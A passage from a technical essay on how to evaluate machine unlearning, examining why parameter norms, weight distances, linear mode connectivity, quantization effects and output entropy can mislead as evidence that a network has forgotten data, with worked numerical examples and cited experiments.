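where G is the steepest slope of the loss in the region that the weights can occupy. The penalty also limits the norm of the best weights to √(2M/μ), where M is the largest loss on any example when all the weights are zero. Raising μ therefore tightens the limits on both the norm and the effect of a deletion.

Among models trained with different penalties, those with smaller norms would probably retain less information. But an evaluator usually compares one model before and after deletion, with the same penalty μ, and the result doesn't justify treating a change in that model's norm as a change in information. The argument also requires a loss with a single lowest point, which is true for the linear user weights but not for an ordinary deep network.

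Uniform decay is a crude way to forget because it shrinks useful and useless weights at the same rate. In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) give each weight its own decay rate and adjust that rate during training according to how it affects the prediction error. A weight that loses a fraction λ of its value per step retains information from roughly the last 1/λ steps. They tested the method on a stream of data with 20 inputs, only five of which affected the answer. Every 20 steps, the correct weight for one of those five changed sign. The decay rates settled near 0.9 for the irrelevant inputs, a memory of about one step, and near 0.02 for the relevant ones, a memory of about 50 steps. The average squared error was 1.65, compared with 2.73 for the best single decay rate.

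In a second experiment, a network classified handwritten characters while the researchers reshuffled the labels every 2,500 images. The network needed to forget the old labels but keep what it had learned about shapes. Accuracy was 33.5% with the same decay in every layer and 80.1% with fixed decay in the last layer alone. Adaptive decay rates in the last layer raised it only to 80.7%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right layer. (Ramesh and colleagues derived their method for linear models, and extending it to all the layers reduced accuracy to 53.5%.) This is another reason to measure the norm layer by layer, because in a task like this one a fall in the last layer's norm could well be the intended forgetting, while a fall in the earlier layers might mean that the network was losing its knowledge of shapes.

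### The smallest model that fits the retain set

Large networks often have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings of the weights fit it perfectly. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out an awkward consequence. A model that fits all its training data perfectly also fits the retain set perfectly, so "fits the retain set" can't be the definition of successful unlearning. The original model already meets it. Many unlearning methods can't even get started, because at a perfect fit the slope of the loss is zero on both the retain set and the forget set. Methods that follow the slope then leave the weights where they are, apart from any noise they add. (The argument applies to losses that reach their minimum at a perfect fit, such as squared error.)

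Block and colleagues therefore define the goal as the *simplest* model that fits the retain set, and one of their measures of simplicity is the parameter norm. This is a reasonable choice because solutions that fit the training data equally well can behave very differently on new data, and *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) argues from linear regression that the norm is a practical proxy for complexity.

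A model with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a target of 1. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both examples, and their norm is √2, or about 1.41. If we delete the second example, any weights of the form (1, w₂) fit the one that remains, and the smallest are (1, 0), with a norm of 1. The original weights still fit perfectly, but they no longer have the smallest norm.

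In linear models like this one, reaching the goal means keeping the part of the weights that lies along the retained inputs and removing the rest. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

|original|² = |goal|² + |removed part|².

Here 2 = 1 + 1. If a method reaches the goal exactly, the fall in the squared norm equals the squared size of what it removed. I know of no better case for reading a fall in the norm as forgetting, but it works only because we already know that the method reached the goal. Someone who sees only the norm can't tell the following models apart:

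| Weights | Norm | Output for the retained input | Output for the deleted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), the goal | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

The models with weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same norm, but the first still leans towards the deleted answer, while the second has overshot and leans away from it. The model with weights (0, 1) has the same norm as the goal, but it has forgotten the example it was supposed to keep and still remembers the deleted one. Checking the retain set would reveal that mistake, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other five models, which all answer the retained input correctly.

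In networks with more than one layer, even complete forgetting can leave the norm unchanged. Block and colleagues construct a two-layer linear network that fits the same two examples, then change its weights so that it outputs zero for every input. They use this network to show that a method can go wrong if nothing limits how far the weights move. In the smallest version, with three inputs, the squares of the weights add up to 5 both before and after the change, so the parameter norm stays at 2.24.

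Their practical method is designed to shrink the weights only in directions that leave the outputs on retained examples roughly unchanged. In one test, they trained a small network on points from a sine curve, mixed with false points at a height of 1.5, and then tried to make it forget the false points. After 1,000 passes through the data, the median over 20 trials of the largest distance from the true curve was 0.84 with their method, 1.29 with an ordinary penalty on the norm, and 1.58 with fine-tuning on the retained points alone. The spreads overlap, but of the two methods that deliberately reduce the norm, the one that restricts the directions did better, as we would expect from the table.

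A network can move from memorising to a general rule without its parameter norm falling. In this change, called grokking, the network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. One explanation is that weight decay gradually removes what the network memorised, which would make a falling norm a sign of grokking. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked while their norm rose throughout training with the Adam optimiser. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports a small network that learned addition modulo 97. Without weight decay, its norm rose after memorisation with no harm to its performance on new sums. Neither experiment tested unlearning, and the networks may have kept what they had memorised.

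### Changing the norm without changing the answers

So far the norm has fallen because something in the network changed. It can also fall when nothing of substance has. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so for any positive c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

If an engineer multiplies all L layers of a bias-free ReLU network by c, each layer passes the factor on to the next and the logits end up multiplied by c^L. With ten layers and c = 0.9, the norm falls by 10% and the logits shrink to 35% of their former size. As in the earlier three-layer example, every answer stays the same, including those on the forget set. Anyone with the weights can divide them by 0.9 and get the original network back. (Networks with biases allow the same trick if the engineer multiplies the biases of layer l by c^l.)

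A sensible correction is to divide out the overall scale. Let s be the typical size of the logits on the retain set. Then the quantity

|w| / s^(1/L)

doesn't change when every layer is multiplied by c, because the top and the bottom both shrink by a factor of c. A three-layer network with a norm of 10 and typical logits of 8 scores 10/2 = 5. After halving, its norm is 5, its typical logits are 1, and it still scores 5. This takes care of uniform shrinking but not of shrinking that differs between layers.

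For example, multiply one layer by a positive number a and divide the next by a. The two factors cancel:

(W₂/a) · ReLU(aW₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x).

This rescaling, which multiplies W₁ by a and divides W₂ by a, leaves the logits unchanged for every input, but the sum of squares for the two layers becomes a²|W₁|² + |W₂|²/a². If the layers start with norms of 10 and 1, their combined norm is 10.05. With a² = 0.1, both layers have a norm of 3.16, and the combined norm falls by more than half, to 4.47.

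Training with weight decay tends to balance the layers on its own, because balancing them reduces the weight-decay penalty without increasing the loss. Part of the drop in parameter norm after a fine-tuning run may therefore come from rebalancing. A control run with the same decay helps, but the unlearned model and the control may not end up equally balanced.

The best fix is to rebalance both models before comparing their norms. If a hidden unit's incoming weights have norm p and its outgoing weights have norm q, rescaling the unit can reduce its contribution to the squared parameter norm from p² + q² to as little as 2pq, when the two norms are equal. Rebalancing a deeper network means repeating this for every unit until the total stops falling. Block and colleagues prove a related result for linear networks, where the smallest possible parameter norm requires all the layers to have equal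 norms. If ρ is the norm of the single set of weights equivalent to the whole network, each of the L layers must have a norm of ρ^(1/L).

This makes the comparison fairer, since rescaling individual units no longer affects it. But the balanced norm is the smallest norm within one family of equivalent networks, and two networks from different families can have the same balanced norm. For example, models with weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have no hidden units to rebalance, and their norms are equal.

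Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. Batch normalisation, for instance, subtracts a unit's average m over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation s. If the weights feeding that unit are multiplied by a positive number a, its value z, average and standard deviation are all multiplied by a too, and the result doesn't change:

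(az − am) / (as) = (z − m) / s.

The engineer could shrink these weights a thousandfold with almost no effect on the output. The small remaining effect comes from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Weight decay can also shrink these weights, and the resulting fall in their norm is not evidence of forgetting.

The scale of such weights does affect later training. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so at the same learning rate, plain gradient descent takes a step twice as long, or four times as large relative to the weights. Adam partly compensates for this. Even so, a network with small weights might relearn forgotten material quickly for reasons unrelated to any information it has retained.

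In many language models, normalisation acts on the running total of the outputs of many layers. Shrinking one layer reduces its share of that total and so changes the normalised result, but shrinking every contribution equally does not. The layers' relative sizes are therefore more informative than the overall norm. Gupta and colleagues changed this balance by making 2,000 edits to a single layer of the language model GPT2-XL. The norm of the edited matrix rose, but the activations in a much later layer shrank to roughly half their original size.

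An evaluator can remove the meaningless scale by dividing each normalised unit's incoming weights by their norm. Each unit's incoming weights then have a norm of exactly 1 both before and after unlearning, so comparing these norms is uninformative, and any remaining difference is in the direction of the weights.

### Losing information while the norm rises or stays level

The opposite error is to conclude from a steady or rising norm that a network has forgotten nothing. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes one simple approach to unlearning, which is to add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For a network with d weights, the expected squared norm afterwards is

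|w|² + dσ².

If a million weights have a typical size of 0.05, adding noise of the same typical size raises their norm from 50 to about 71. The noise also destroys information, as in the earlier description-length example for a single weight. In the experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, more noise left less information about the deleted images but caused more errors on test images. Their paper therefore contains two ways to reduce the remaining information: a stronger penalty, which lowers the norm, and more noise, which raises it.

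If the developer reports σ, an evaluator can subtract dσ² from the squared norm to remove the misleading rise. In the example, this brings the norm back to about 50, its value before the noise. But the evaluator still can't tell how much information the noise destroyed, because that depends on how precisely each weight had to be set.

Networks can also lose abilities while their norm grows during ordinary updates. In Gupta and colleagues' editing experiments, models got worse at general language tasks as edits accumulated, while the norms of the edited matrices kept rising. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives a formula for this growth under one common type of edit and finds that the squared norm rises exponentially with the number of edits. These losses were unintended, but an evaluator who looked only at the norm would miss them.

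What a model answers can even change while the norm stays exactly the same. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, edit facts by multiplying a weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R, meaning one that rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

|RW|² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = |W|²,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. They choose R so that the model gives the new answers to the edited questions while its other outputs change as little as possible. In tests on three language models, this worked better than the usual approach of adding an update to the matrix, and the models kept about 96% of their general abilities. The tests covered what the models answered, so the old facts may still be recoverable. But they rule out any simple rule that an unchanged norm means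 unchanged knowledge.

No rescaling can correct for this, because the norm reduces millions of parameters to one number, and rotating the parameter vector leaves that number unchanged.

### A small fact in a large sum

Even when the norm moves in the right direction, the change may be too small to detect. Suppose a network has 100 million weights with a typical size of 0.02. Their squares add up to 40,000, so the norm is 200. One fact accounts for a component of the weights with 1,000 entries of 0.02 each, at right angles to everything else. The squares of those entries add up to 0.4, so perfectly deleting the fact would reduce the norm only from 200 to 199.999. If the norms of otherwise identical control runs differ by 0.1%, that difference is 0.2, or 200 times the effect of deleting the fact.

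Measuring a single layer helps. If the whole component lies in one layer with a million weights, that layer's norm falls from 20 to 19.99, or by 0.05%. This relative drop is 100 times as large as the whole network's, but still smaller than a spread of 0.1%. Measuring one layer also requires knowing which layer to look at, and a fact may be spread over several.

A more precise approach is to look at particular directions in the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* splits each weight matrix into components and estimates how sharply the average loss over many examples curves along each one. Components that many examples rely on have high curvature, because disturbing them raises the loss on all those examples. Components that serve only a few memorised examples have low curvature. The researchers tested this on image classifiers trained on data in which 10% of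 the labels were random, so a network could learn those labels only by memorising them. Deleting the low-curvature components reduced the share of random labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67% to 71.7%.

Deleting these components makes the network forget and lowers the norm, but the size of the drop doesn't show what the network forgot. The components are orthogonal, so deleting one of size k lowers the squared norm by k² regardless of what it encodes. Deleting high-curvature components of the same total size would lower the norm by the same amount, but it would damage abilities that the network uses all the time.

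Curvature doesn't fully solve the problem of finding a small fact either, because separating what many examples use from what few examples use differs from separating the retain set from the forget set. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), the paper behind the Goodfire article, lists needing no forget set as an advantage of the method. But the same edit that suppressed memorised text in language models also made them worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source to consult. To isolate the change due to one forget set, an evaluator has to subtract one model's weights from another's before taking the norm.

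## Measuring how far the weights have moved

Weight distance is the norm of the difference between two models' weights. Expanding the square shows how it relates to the two parameter norms:

|θ₁ − θ₂|² = |θ₁|² + |θ₂|² − 2⟨θ₁, θ₂⟩.

The last term depends on the angle between the two sets of weights, which can't be calculated from the norms alone. Two models that both have a norm of 200 can be anywhere from 0 to 400 apart. Distance can also detect small edits that barely change the norm. In the earlier example, deleting one fact lowered the norm from 200 to 199.999, but it moved the weights by √0.4, or about 0.63.

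Researchers measure an unlearned model's distance from the original model and from a retrained model. They hope the first distance is large, because it is zero if the unlearning method does nothing, and the second is small, because it is zero if the method reproduces the retrained model perfectly. A model can move far from the original without getting closer to the retrained model. In the earlier two-weight example, the original model was (1, 1) and the goal was (1, 0). A model at (1, −1) is 2 units from the original but 1 unit from the goal, as far as the original was.

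### Distance from a retrained model

In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) call the distance between the unlearned model's weights and a retrained model's weights the verification error. They recommend it because a small value implies success on many other measures. For example, as the distance shrinks to zero, the two models' outputs on any fixed set of inputs converge. They also prove that a small average distance makes the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights close. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the noise in training, and it covers only methods whose update is determined by the starting weights and the order of the data.

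A large distance, on the other hand, may mean nothing. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

1 · ReLU(2x) + 3 · ReLU(−x).

Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. The weights go from (2, −1, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, 3, 1), a distance of √26, or 5.1, which is more than either network's norm of 3.9. A layer with 512 hidden units has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings, all with identical outputs.

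There is no reason to expect two training runs with different random seeds to produce the same ordering of neurons, or even the same solution. If they end with unrelated weights, each with a norm of 200, they will be about 200√2, or 283, apart. The original and unlearned models could then both be about 283 from the retrained one, regardless of what the unlearning method achieved.

Starting the retrained model from the same initial weights, with the same data order, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Thudi and colleagues note that tiny numerical errors can send two otherwise identical runs to different final weights. An evaluator should therefore retrain several times and report how far the retrained models are from each other and from the original. If the unlearned model is no closer to the retrained models than the original was, the measurement offers no evidence of progress.

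Thudi and colleagues also checked whether verification error agrees with membership inference. They trained 27 sets of original, unlearned and retrained classifiers under different settings, and scored how strongly each unlearned model's outputs suggested that it had trained on the deleted record. If both measures tracked forgetting, they should be positively correlated, but the correlations were −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100.

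To avoid the cost of retraining, Thudi and colleagues derive an estimate that needs no retrained model:

e = η² · |w_t − w₀| · σ · (t − 1)/2.

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, w₀ and w_t are the weights before and after training, and σ is the loss's sharpest curvature, averaged over training. The estimate applies to the paper's own unlearning method, which adds back the deleted record's gradient, calculated at the starting weights. A developer can use the estimate to help train a model so that later unlearning is easier, but not to evaluate a model that another method has already changed.

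Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, conclude that weight distance is too misleading and compare outputs instead. They measure the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models' predictions, the average squared difference in their logits, and the gap in test accuracy. Reordering the hidden units changes none of these measures, but like any test of outputs, they can miss information that remains in the hidden layers.

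### Distance from the original model

An unlearned model usually starts from the original model's weights and keeps their ordering, so the distance between the two models' weights is much easier to interpret. The main evidence that this distance matters comes from the airplane experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues.

They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights. They used a published score to select the 500 airplane images, choosing ones that are hard for a network to classify unless it has trained on them. When they used typical or randomly chosen airplanes instead, a network retrained without them classified nearly all of them correctly, so a recovery could not be detected.

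After unlearning, the researchers trained each network for ten more passes over the retain set, adding 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured accuracy on forgotten images they had not added. The near-complete recovery described earlier occurred without adding any forgotten images, whereas the retrained network improved only slightly even when the researchers added some. Accuracy also recovered for many methods when the forget set was 500 unusual images from all ten classes, although the methods differed more.

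Three of the most vulnerable methods change the network's outputs or hidden-layer activations and don't directly constrain its weights. SCRUB pushes the output probabilities on the forget set away from the original model's. Random relabelling gives each picture in the forget set a new random label at every step, which is close to training for uniform outputs. Circuit Breakers pushes the hidden-layer activations away from their original values. All three left the weights close to their original values.

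Methods that act on the weights moved them further and resisted better. One fine-tuned the network on the retain set with weight decay, and another used an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and drives many to zero. Fine-tuning without either penalty failed to unlearn the pictures in the first place.

Siddiqui and colleagues then increased the distance on purpose. In one method, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repaired the network by fine-tuning it on the retain set. Noise with standard deviation σ moves d weights a total distance of about σ√d, which here is about 66 before fine-tuning. In another, they trained on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. These two methods moved the ResNet-18 weights furthest and were much more resistant than the earlier ones.

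Because the researchers deliberately changed the distance, this is better evidence than a correlation among existing methods. It still doesn't isolate distance as the cause, since noise also destroys information, and the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. The method that rewards distance also became vulnerable when the researchers reused their ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights. They suspect the settings needed retuning.

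*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language models trained to stop producing toxic text. Its method, REPO, makes the hidden-layer activations for toxic text indistinguishable from those for harmless text. REPO moved the weights considerably further from the original model than DPO and NPO, two methods that act on output probabilities. The paper measured this distance block by block and found the largest difference in the later blocks.

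They then fine-tuned the models on ten toxic examples. In GPT-2 Medium, average toxicity on a separate set of prompts rose from 0.206 to 0.294 with REPO, from 0.224 to 0.357 with DPO, and from 0.230 to 0.377 with NPO. REPO has no term that rewards distance, so a method that acts on hidden layers can also move the weights a long way. However, the three methods differ in much more than distance, and any of those differences could explain why toxicity rose least with REPO.

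### The straight line between two models

Linear mode connectivity is a test of the networks that lie between two models. An evaluator mixes the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂,

and tests the resulting network at values of t from 0 to 1. A barrier is a place where the loss rises above the same weighted average of the losses at the two ends. If the ends have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, a loss of 2 at the halfway point is a barrier. If there is no barrier, the models are linearly connected, which researchers often take as a sign that they work in similar ways.

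Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original and retrained networks, even though both started from the same random weights. They also found barriers for the methods with weight decay and the L1 penalty, but none for SCRUB. This fits the recovery results, because if no barrier separates an unlearned network from the original, a little ordinary training may be enough to return it to the original.

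To test this, they trained a network to have a high loss at the midpoint between its weights and the original network's. This created a larger barrier than any other method did, but the weights didn't move very far. The network resisted well on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it was less resistant than the networks trained with noise or a direct reward for distance. They concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than connectivity does.

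A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. Averaging the two-unit network above with its reordered copy gives

2 · ReLU(0.5x) + 2 · ReLU(0.5x).

For x = −1, both original versions output 3 and their average outputs 0. Something similar happens in practice. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers trained on the same problem in number theory. Each pair agreed on at least 98.8% of test predictions, and the average was 99.2%, yet large barriers separated the models. Conversely, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that linearly connected models can be far apart compared with the distance they moved in training.

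Cheng and Amiri's *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) extends the test to the forget set, where a sudden fall in loss counts as a barrier because it means the forgotten material has come back. The paper mostly looks for straight or curved paths between two unlearned models. When the models differed only in their random seed, the largest barrier on the forget-set measures averaged 3.0. When one model was also trained on its examples in a planned order, the average was 8.8. The unlearning objective was the same both times, so a barrier may reflect how a model was trained and be weak evidence of what it forgot.

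A smooth path between two models also doesn't guarantee that they have forgotten similarly. Cheng and Amiri connected the weights of two language models that had unlearned a set of news articles with RMU, a method that pushes activations on the forget set towards a random direction. Scores for recall of the articles and for retained knowledge barely changed along the path. But a privacy score, which compares membership inference on each model with the same attack on a retrained model and is ideally zero, swung between +100 and −100.

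They also moved a model's weights in a straight line from the original values to the unlearned ones. The model lost its word-for-word memory of the text early on and deeper knowledge only later. The amount a model has forgotten is therefore not necessarily proportional to how far its weights have moved.

### Large distances without forgetting

Random damage can also move the weights a long way while removing little knowledge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) added noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The noise moved the weights by about 404, but accuracy on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Further training on harmless data then lowered it by another 2.7 points. Someone who looked only at the distance and the lack of recovery would call the model robust, even though it had forgotten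 almost nothing.

Distance also failed to distinguish between real unlearning methods. Chen and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and measured how much of each answer a model could complete word for word after seeing the beginning. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on the retain set, the forget set, or both, and averaged the rise in this score. In Llama-3.2-1B, NPO and RMU had moved the weights almost equally far, by 0.75 and 0.77, but the average rise was 0.12 for NPO and 0.42 for RMU.

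They propose a different measure, the forget-retain alignment gap, which depends on *which* weights moved. It starts by running the original model on 128 short passages from each set and recording how active each input to a layer is. Let f_j and r_j be the activity of input j on the forget and retain passages. For the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i, they calculate

F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j,

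with a tiny constant in each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. F is large for weights that matter more for the forget set, and R is large for those that matter more for the retain set. If D is the list of squared weight changes, then

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they don't overlap.

For example, take two weights of size 1. The input to weight A has an activity of 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the input to weight B has the reverse. Three updates with the same distance get very different scores:

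| Squared changes to A and B | Distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 | −0.94 |

The rationale is that the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so if an input is inactive on the retain set, fine-tuning on the retain set can't undo a change to that input's weights. The argument is weaker when the attacker also has some of the forget set, because those examples make the inputs active again.

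Chen and colleagues nevertheless tested the score against fine-tuning on both sets together. They used 30 unlearned models, leaving out noise controls and models whose general performance had collapsed. A good predictor of resistance should have a rank correlation with recovery close to −1. The correlation was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for the alignment score. Six of the models came from the researchers' own unlearning method, which zeroes weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, so those models would naturally score well. Without them, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the alignment score.

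They acknowledge that the score separates targeted edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones. Their averages suggest a more serious problem. In the 1B model, NPO scores 0.000 and RMU 0.004, although RMU recovered far more. The 3B model shows the same pattern, with scores of 0.002 and 0.007. The score is therefore useful for checking whether an update targets the right weights, but not for choosing between two methods that change nearly every weight a little. The experiments also cover only a few benchmarks, mostly with small models.

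These results are consistent with the image experiments. A very small distance is a reason to suspect that the original knowledge is still there. A large distance is encouraging only if performance has fallen on the forget set and held up on the retain set, and even then the knowledge may still be recoverable.

### Rounding the weights

Small weight changes also carry a practical risk, because companies often round a language model's weights to save memory. This is called quantization. In a simple version with N bits, the spacing between allowed values is

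Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1),

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing is 0.1 with 4 bits and 0.00625 with 8 bits.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights can bring back unlearned text. They tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With the methods that also tried to protect the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two 4-bit procedures that use sample text to adjust the rounding gave similar results to simple rounding.

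One of the methods combined gradient ascent on the books with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. The models' scores for continuing passages from the books word for word were:

| Model | Before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |

The score of the retrained model, the important control, stayed low after rounding, so rounding doesn't create knowledge of the books. The unlearned model must still have held that knowledge, even though it scored slightly below the retrained model before rounding.

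Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little the weights change. To protect a model's other abilities, unlearning experiments typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama3-8B's original training peaked at 0.0003. The unlearned weights therefore stay close to the originals, and most round to the same values. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a change of less than half the spacing often leaves a weight in the same interval.

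A small change can still alter a weight's rounded value if the weight is close to a boundary between intervals. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, a change of size δ (smaller than Δ) crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ. In the example above, a change of 0.001 alters the rounded value of about 1% of weights with 4 bits and 16% with 8 bits. Each weight that crosses a boundary changes by a whole step, so rounding turns a coordinated pattern of small changes into a few scattered large ones.

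An evaluator can measure this without further training by rounding both models, counting the weights that still differ, and then testing the rounded unlearned model on the forget set. As with distance, a good result means little if the model no longer works. Gradient ascent without protection for other abilities scored zero on the forgotten books before and after 4-bit rounding, but it also scored zero on the retained material.

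One remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. With this remedy, the method in the table had a word-for-word score of 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after. But the remedy lowered the rounded model's score on retained knowledge from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, it lowered the score on a test of general factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero.

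Later work suggests that unlearning can survive rounding with less loss of general ability. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that changes a language model's internal representations of the unwanted knowledge. Across several models and datasets, the forgetting largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. Whether knowledge returns after rounding therefore depends on the unlearning method and its settings, so evaluators need to test each case.

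## Testing whether outputs have become uniform

An evaluator who can't see a model's weights may still see the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. Checking whether these are uniform takes only a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide which inputs to test, how to average the results and what to compare them with.

### Measuring a classifier

This test calculates the entropy H of the unlearned classifier's prediction on each example in the forget set. Dividing H by ln C, where C is the number of classes, gives a score from 0 to 1 that is comparable across classifiers with different numbers of classes. The KL divergence from uniform is ln C − H, so it adds no information. The test then repeats the calculation for the classifier's predictions on unseen examples of the same kind and, if a retrained model is available, for that model's predictions on the forget set.

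The test should average the entropies of the individual predictions, rather than take the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose a ten-class network assigns all its probability to one class for every picture, but predicts each class equally often. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, so the average entropy is zero. If you average the predictions first, the result is uniform, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. The spread of the entropies also matters, because an average of 1.15 nats could mean that every prediction is moderately uncertain, or that half are certain and half are uniform.

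As an earlier example showed, a ten-class network can practically rule out the correct class and still have almost the maximum entropy, so KL(p ‖ u) hardly reacts. The reverse divergence is

KL(u ‖ p) = −ln C − (ln p₁ + … + ln p_C)/C,

If the correct class has a probability of one in ten billion and the other nine classes share the rest equally, KL(u ‖ p) is 1.98 nats, while KL(p ‖ u) is 0.11. KL(u ‖ p) is larger because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Reporting both helps distinguish a network that is unsure from one that has learned to avoid the right answer.

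### Measuring a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the maximum entropy of these probabilities at each position is ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats.

An evaluator can collect the predictions in two ways. One is to feed the model the forgotten text and record the entropy of its prediction for each token, which tests whether the model could continue the text from a correct beginning. The other is to ask a question and record the entropy as the model writes its own response, which is closer to what a user would see.

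Averaging entropy over positions can hide the fact that a model still reveals deleted information. Suppose a model's predictions are uniform at nine positions of a ten-token answer, but at the tenth it puts all its probability on one token. The average entropy is 9.34 nats, or 90% of the maximum, but if that token is a deleted surname, the model has revealed it. The evaluator should therefore mark the tokens that carry the deleted information, and report the mean and lowest entropy for those tokens separately. Low entropy on other tokens often doesn't indicate a failure to forget, since any competent model can predict the word after "the United States of".

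Predictive entropy also differs from the variety of words in a finished response. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "token entropy" for a measure of that variety. The paper introduced it to detect damaged models, such as one that correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then wrote "work" repeatedly. Predictive entropy can be very low while a model repeats a word, and very high while it produces a wide variety of words.

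### Why methods train for uniform outputs

Training for uniform outputs has a definite stopping point, unlike gradient ascent, and the gradients show why. Let p_y be the probability of the forgotten answer. Gradient ascent pushes down that answer's logit with a force of 1 − p_y, which approaches its maximum of 1 as the answer becomes impossible. It therefore pushes hardest when there is nothing left to suppress. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit of answer k is

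−p_k (ln p_k + H),

which is zero for every answer once the prediction is uniform.

*Get Confused Cautiously* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2024) compared gradient ascent with entropy maximisation on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. The forget set was 15,000 passages that the models had memorised during their original training. In the largest model, gradient ascent removed all the measured memorisation but reduced the model's writing to repetition. Its score for similarity to human writing fell from 0.790 to 0.010, compared with 0.713 after entropy maximisation.

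However, much of the memorised text also survived entropy maximisation. The model's memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens in the passages that it predicted exactly, fell only from 96.6% to 70.1%. Without a retrained model to compare against, it's hard to tell how much of the 70.1% comes from memory, because some tokens are easy to predict anyway. The researchers also updated only a small selection of the weights, which may have limited the effect. An evaluator can't assume that training a model for uniform outputs has made them uniform.

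A uniform target is also attractive because it requires no retrained model. Yuan and colleagues argue that a retrained language model would be a bad target even if one were available. They fine-tuned a model on the TOFU questions about invented authors, omitting the forget set, and asked it about the omitted authors. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 74% of the answers as hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions. For example, one author's father was a civil engineer and her mother was unemployed, but the model's answer listed them as a makeup artist and a research scientist.

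If a company deletes someone's data and its model then invents facts about them, that person may have to publish the truth to correct the record. Yuan and colleagues therefore aim for the behaviour of a network with random weights, which has no knowledge of anyone and guesses evenly. Their method minimises

α · (average of KL(P_t ‖ u) over all tokens t) + loss on the retain set,

where P_t is the prediction for token t and α sets the strength of forgetting. The average covers the questions as well as the answers.

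They used this method to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, and measured what it still knew about other people and its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz:

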